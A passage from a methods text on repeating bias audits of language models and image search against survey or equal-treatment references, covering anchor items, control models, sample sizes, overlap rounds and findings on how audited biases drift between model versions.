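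The control model is an open-weight model that the auditor stores and runs in every round. Since its weights can't change, any shift in its results beyond chance must come from the prompts, the software or the scoring. The auditor has to host it because companies that serve open-weight models may alter them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

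If the assistant's share of "yes" rises by 6 points and the control model's by 5, the instrument has probably changed. Subtracting the 5 points is risky, because the control model has its own sampling error and a changed instrument may affect the two models differently. It is better to find the fault and rescore the stored answers, or repeat the round. A fault that affects only the audited system, such as a change in the provider's default settings, won't show up in the control model's results.

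Anchor items stay the same, word for word, in every round. The auditor can add other items but should calculate the change from the anchors alone. If ten items have an average bias of +0.10 and the auditor adds five with an average of −0.05, the overall figure drops to +0.05 even though the system hasn't changed.

Smith's second law covers anchors whose wording no longer measures the same thing. A 1930s proposal to pay older couples $200 a month was generous then and would be miserly now. Other anchors stop being informative because nearly everyone comes to agree with them, as happened with several American questions about racial integration. In a number of these cases, the General Social Survey asked the old and new items together before dropping the old ones. An auditor should do the same, and should choose anchors whose answers can still shift in either direction.

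Once an audit is public, a developer can tune a system on its items, deliberately or not. To guard against this, the auditor should randomly divide the items into a published set and a secret set before the first round. If bias later shrinks on the published items but not on the secret ones, the system was probably tuned on the published items. The residents' answers to the secret items must also stay secret. The auditor can add random text to the secret file, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents, and then publish a hash of the file to prove that it existed.

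Each query shows secret items to the provider, so they become less secret with use. Replacing perhaps a quarter of them each round limits the exposure and leaves enough to compare rounds. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't recognise them and send them to a different model.

### Overlap rounds

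An auditor who has to change the instrument can measure the effect of the change with an overlap round. The European Social Survey, for example, interviewed people only face to face in its first nine rounds, from 2002 to 2018, and is now moving to questionnaires that people fill in themselves (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, 2026). In the current round, half of the British sample gets an interviewer and the other half gets a web or paper questionnaire (UKRI, *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026*, 2026), so researchers can estimate how much of any jump in the results comes from the new method.

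An auditor can do the same by randomly assigning half of the prompts to the old instrument and half to the new one in the same week. The difference between the two halves' results estimates the break in the series. For larger changes, Smith et al. (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, recommend starting with a small parallel run, extending it if no major difference appears, and then switching over while keeping a small part of the sample on the old method.

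Overlap is also useful when a provider replaces a model. Running the old and new models on the same day separates the effect of the replacement from the effects of anything else that changed during the year. Facchini could do this for only one of four pairs because the other three original models were no longer available.

If the reference survey changes its method or wording, the auditor needs data collected with both the old and new versions over the same period. Without that overlap, a shift caused by the survey change would look like a change in the population's norms.

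### How many answers are needed to detect a change

A standard test at the 5% level will detect a real change 80% of the time if the change is 2.8 standard errors. Near 50%, the difference between two shares based on $n$ independent answers each has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a change of 5 points,

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{2.8^2\times0.5}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}570\text{ answers per round.}$$

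A change of 2.5 points would take about 6,300. Raising the chance of detection to 90% for the 5-point change would take about 2,100.

What counts as an independent answer depends on the claim. For a claim about one item across the whole range of wordings, the auditor needs one answer to each of 1,570 separately drawn prompts. For an average over a fixed list of 40 items, about 40 such answers per item are enough. For a claim about manners in general, the items are the independent units. Huang made 1.35 million calls but counted at most 18 independent dilemmas in each comparison. Kaplan, who treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit, found that the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three. At a factor of three, the auditor would need about 4,700 answers instead of 1,570.

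Using the same prompts in both rounds can reduce the number of answers the audit needs, because stable differences between the prompts cancel, as in the paired comparisons of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Suppose the system answers "yes" 90% of the time to half of the prompts and 10% of the time to the rest. The variance of an answer to a given prompt is then 0.09 instead of 0.25, and about 565 answers per round are enough. With the prompts fixed, repeated answers to one prompt also count as independent. However, the conclusion applies only to those prompts.

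The auditor can estimate these variances in a pilot. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) also recommends a pilot, for audits of how often models recommend particular brands. Its first version gave fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the method, withdrew them because they came from synthetic data.

The figure of 1,570 answers accounts only for sampling error in the system's answers. That is enough for a comparison against the original reference, because the reference's own sampling error cancels. If the reference is updated, the sampling errors of both surveys add to the uncertainty. If the council surveys a new sample of 400 residents in each round, the smallest detectable change in bias rises from 5 points to about 11. An overlap round also adds sampling error. With 1,570 answers from each instrument in that round, the smallest detectable change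 across the break is about 7 points.

A result of "no change" also needs a margin. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the assistant's share rises by 1 point with a standard error of 1.8, the interval runs from about −2 to +4, so the auditor can rule out a change of more than 4 points but not a change of 3.

### What starts a new round

An auditor should start a new round after a set interval, such as a year, and earlier if the model or the reference changes. Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it serves the same model, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. The auditor should start a round whenever the provider announces a model's retirement, redirects requests to another model or returns a new model name. Facchini would tie repeat audits to such events instead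 of the calendar, but providers don't announce every change, so a set interval is still useful.

Cheap monitoring can detect some unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and tracked the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of this costs about $0.14. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to detect changes from the replies alone. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the system's norms, so the auditor should then run the anchor items.

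New reference data should also start a round, unless the release only corrects an existing survey wave, in which case the auditor can recalculate the old results. Most references change slowly. Across 504 attitudes in the General Social Survey, Rosenfeld found an average change of 0.34 percentage points a year, compared with 1.67 for same-sex marriage, one of the fastest changes on record. The residents' 8-point change on photographing food would take more than 23 years at the average rate and almost five at the rate for same-sex marriage. Manners may change faster than the average attitude, but if a reference moves by 8 points in a single year, the auditor should first check whether the survey's method or wording changed.

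### A checklist for comparing two rounds

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the prompts, parsing rules and analysis plan match the hashes published before the first round? | Look for an overlap round. Without one, treat the scores as separate measurements. |
| Do the logs show the same access route, temperature and reasoning level? | The change may come from the settings. |
| Do the logs give the requested and returned model names for both rounds? | Nobody can be sure which model the scores describe. |
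| Does the comparison use only anchor items, with the same weights? | Recalculate it from the anchors. |
| Did the same rules and scoring model label the answers from both rounds? | Rescore the raw answers from both. |
| Did the control model's results stay the same, within chance? | Suspect the instrument before the system. |
| Is the change larger than the difference between immediate replicates? | Treat it as chance, and ask how large a change the audit could have missed. |
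| Does the report give the bias against both the original and the updated reference, with file versions? | The change may be the population's. |
| If the survey's wording or method changed, did the old and new versions overlap? | Use only the comparison against the original reference. |
| Do the undisclosed items show the same change as the published ones? | Suspect training on the published items. |
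| Did the system refuse about equally often in both rounds? | Check whether the change survives if refusals count as a separate answer. |

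## What repeated audits have found

Researchers have compared Google's image search results with US labour statistics several times since 2013. These comparisons are the closest precedent for repeating an audit against a consensus. Later studies have repeated audits of language models, but with other kinds of reference.

### Image searches for occupations

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson searched Google Images for 96 occupations in July 2013 and downloaded the top 100 results for each. Three crowd workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers then dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label, such as firefighters, who often appeared as dark silhouettes, and hairdressers, who often appeared with a client. They kept 45 occupations, whose gender shares did not differ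 significantly from those of all 535 in the official statistics.

In an occupation where half of the workers are women, an estimated 45% of the pictures would show women (95% interval 38.9% to 48.2%). There was also weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the pictures exaggerated existing imbalances. The two effects add up in male-dominated occupations, so the pictures showed too many men, but they roughly cancel in female-dominated ones.

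*An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison using the 2020 workforce. It estimates that women make up 42% of the results for an evenly split occupation, and reports little improvement since the earlier study. Since 42% lies inside the earlier interval, the two estimates are compatible with no change. The paper also found that people of colour made up 16% of those pictured where they made up 22% of the workers. It puts the time between the two sets of data at about five years, but it was closer to seven, because Kay and colleagues made their searches two years before they published.

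Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They searched for the same 96 occupations in December 2019 and found that women made up 45% of the people pictured, up from 37% in the earlier results. The share of pictures that went against an occupation's stereotype rose from 22% to 30%.

These findings are hard to reconcile. If the share of women in the pictures rose by eight points and the workforce changed less, the estimate for an evenly split occupation should have risen too. Differences in the data may explain the discrepancy. Celis and Keswani describe the earlier collection as the top 400 results, a tenth of them labelled, whereas Kay and colleagues describe it as the top 100, all labelled, so the 37% may come from a different set of pictures. In the 2019 data, only 60% of the pictures had a gender label. Neither comparison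 cleanly measures change, though both concern the same search engine and much the same question.

A count of the top 100 results can also miss what most users see. According to Celis and Keswani, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that, for many occupations, pictures of women tended to rank lower than pictures of men. A search engine could therefore show the right share of women overall but too few on the first screen.

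Image generators show a pattern similar to the one from 2013, with errors in the same direction. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, the share of men in pictures of stereotypically male professions was 8.5 percentage points higher than in the global workforce. For stereotypically female professions, it was 2.9 points lower, which was not a significant difference. The two studies covered different kinds of systems and different lists of jobs, so together they don't show a trend over time.

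Kay and colleagues also tested whether search results change people's beliefs about occupations. They asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered gender balance, and asked again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the new estimates. This effect was measured immediately after people saw the results, so it may fade. But if it lasts, a widely used system could shift public beliefs towards its own outputs. Its measured bias against an updated reference based on those beliefs would then shrink, even if the system had not changed.

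### A year of venture-funding decisions

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration that a language model can change while keeping the same name. According to Facchini, they queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June of that year and found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. But in a 2025 study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, which Facchini also cites, an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

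Facchini's own study tested how long an audit result stays true, using 248,400 model calls over 13 months. Each prompt contained a start-up's pitch and a founder's name, pronouns and university, and the model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times per run. The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

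The reference here is equal treatment rather than a cultural consensus, so any gap between the amounts given to founders who differ only in their university counts as a departure. Facchini does not claim that a premium for elite education is unfair. Equal treatment is useful for studying change because it is a fixed reference, so a different result must come from the system, the instrument or chance.

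By September 2026, Facchini could no longer audit three of the four original models in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access route the first audit used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. The table gives some of GPT-4.1's results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

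| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern of GPT-4.1's behaviour had changed during the year (p = 0.005). The audit does not show which effects changed, because no single effect remained significant under the strictest correction. The fall in the elite premium is significant after correction if every call counts as independent evidence (p = 0.029), but not if the 36 names are the independent units (p = 0.585), as they should be for a claim about founders in general.

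It also can't show why the results changed. Facchini favours version drift, such as a new safety filter or default setting, over product drift as the explanation, but calls this an interpretation.

The October replicate helps distinguish real changes from random variation. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved by only 0.01 in those five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. But the effects for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names moved at least half as much in five weeks as over the year, and sometimes about as much, so their yearly changes may be ordinary variation.

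Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, although the settings and the model name in the replies stayed the same, and the change remained significant after the strict correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change was not significant with names as the units, and the premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the audit of each model only once, so it is unclear whether Claude's change was lasting or a normal fluctuation. Two audits a year apart would not have revealed changes over a few weeks or within a single run.

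The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs, including those of the replacement models, showed a premium for elite education. In October, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a premium in 35 of the 36 combinations. For five of the models, the largest premium across pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. An investor could thus still use an old audit to predict which founders a new model was likely to favour, but not by how much. This may not hold for manners, since Facchini chose education partly because its effect was large and common to all the models.

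The choice of scale can also distort a comparison between dates. The elite premium rose from 0.23 standard deviations in Mistral's old model to 0.51 in its new one, although the raw gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The new model's amounts varied much less, so dividing by their standard deviation made a smaller gap look larger. Auditors who report standardised effects should also give the raw differences.

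### Successive releases of open models

Facchini compared one old model with one new one from each provider. In *The Moving Target* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues followed four families of open-weight models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each. They gave all 12 models the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three prompt formats. Most of the benchmarks score a model against an answer key or fixed labels, so this study too differs from an audit against a population's answers.

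Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. As a noise floor, Fan and colleagues simulated the average change with each family's underlying accuracy held constant and got 2.2 points. The simulation treats the three prompt formats as independent and ignores that the questions were the same each time, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but isn't a formal test.

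Newer models were often worse, with declines making up 47.5% of the changes. On a version of BBQ, the benchmark of short passages about people, Qwen's accuracy rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43%. Gemma's fell slightly, from 32% to 30%, and then rose to 65%. In both families, the first change was a poor predictor of the second.

Changes in model size don't explain the result, because the average change was still 7.7 points across the five steps where the number of parameters stayed the same. But all the models are small and now old, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form and altered four of the five benchmarks. The study gives good reason to test each new release, but its 8-point figure doesn't predict how much current commercial systems will change.

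Fan and colleagues would require a new audit after any change to a model's weights, size, training recipe or text formatting. They decline to recommend an interval in months because the gaps between releases ranged from none to about nine months. Their data can't show which of these changes matter most, since each release changed several things at once.

### Bias that moves to another measure

A repeated audit can show progress because the bias has moved to something the audit doesn't measure. With DeepSeek's old model, funded founders from elite universities received 30,435 euros more than funded founders from non-elite ones. With the new model, that gap fell to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the share of founders who got any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of only the amounts given to funded founders would have shown a large improvement and missed the growing gap in who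 got funded.

Facchini cites a similar case from ride-hailing. Earlier research had found that drivers discriminated when accepting requests. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, Mejia and Parker (2021) did not find this discrimination at acceptance, but they did find it in cancellations after acceptance.

Huang's study of moral dilemmas shows how this can happen with yes-or-no questions. A model may lean towards the word "yes", towards whichever option comes first, or towards approving of whatever the question proposes. Swapping "do you approve?" for "do you oppose?" can't separate these tendencies, so Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the labels' meaning and order and the wording of the question. Balancing all of these leaves *verdict attachment*, a preference for the affirmative verdict itself. Huang scores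 each tendency from −1 to +1.

| Model | Effect of swapping "approve" and "oppose" | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two settings | +0.07 and +0.12 | +0.26 and +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 5 has a different response tendency that the swap doesn't reveal, so an auditor who tested only the swap would conclude that Anthropic had almost removed the problem since Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna would also pass, despite having the largest verdict attachment of the ten models. Its attachment appeared with every set of labels and at every reasoning level tested, so it isn't specific to the letters A and B.

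Huang compared different models and did not follow any of them over time. Free-text answers avoided the problem. When another model classified the decisions in those answers, the results agreed closely with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was (median correlation 0.87).

### Yearly audits or audits after every change

Laws differ on when AI systems must be checked. As Facchini explains, New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, which requires employers that use AI tools in hiring to have an outsider test those tools for bias. The result serves as evidence for up to a year. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Its duties take effect in stages, so an auditor has to check which ones currently apply to a given system. Lifelong monitoring seems better suited to models that change, but Facchini reads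 the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that someone else's system depends on.

Many commercial models do not stay available in the same form for a year. If Facchini's first audit had counted as evidence for twelve months, then for the last three to four months it would have covered three models that were no longer available in the same way. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, so even an audit on its release day would have described what that name returned for only eight weeks.

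Facchini examined the public documents of five developers and Together AI to see how much warning they give.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice in the cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months, for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
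| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirecting requests | Only the removal date known, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with practice, the provider gave half the stated notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the published contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which these documents wouldn't show.

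The evidence therefore supports a new audit whenever a model changes, but frequent audits can raise false alarms and take up time. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of six changes in a year has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the system's norms never change. Three days is enough to run a set of prompts, but not to hand-label hundreds of free-text replies or have an independent auditor review the results. If every release required a full audit, small organisations might put off upgrades or treat the audit as a formality.

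Repeating a consensus audit costs less than it first appears. A new model doesn't make the residents' answers out of date, so the council can reuse its survey, which is usually the most expensive part. After each announced change, it could run only the anchor items, and pay for a full audit if the results shifted by more than the normal difference between two back-to-back runs. This shorter run may miss small changes, or changes on subjects the anchors don't cover.

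Sharing audits would also help, because many organisations use the same few models and would not each have to discover that a new release favours elite universities. Facchini suggests testing successive models from a provider as a group, because a bias they share will remain when any one of them is replaced. A shared audit could establish the likely direction of a bias, but each organisation would still need to check its size locally, since the size varied so much between pitches.

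Audits after announced changes still can't replace regularly scheduled ones. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output, but it doesn't give dates. Facchini wants providers to identify the exact model version in every reply, which would be easy and would reveal many unannounced replacements. But it would not have explained the change in Claude Fable 5.1's results, because the name in its replies stayed the same.
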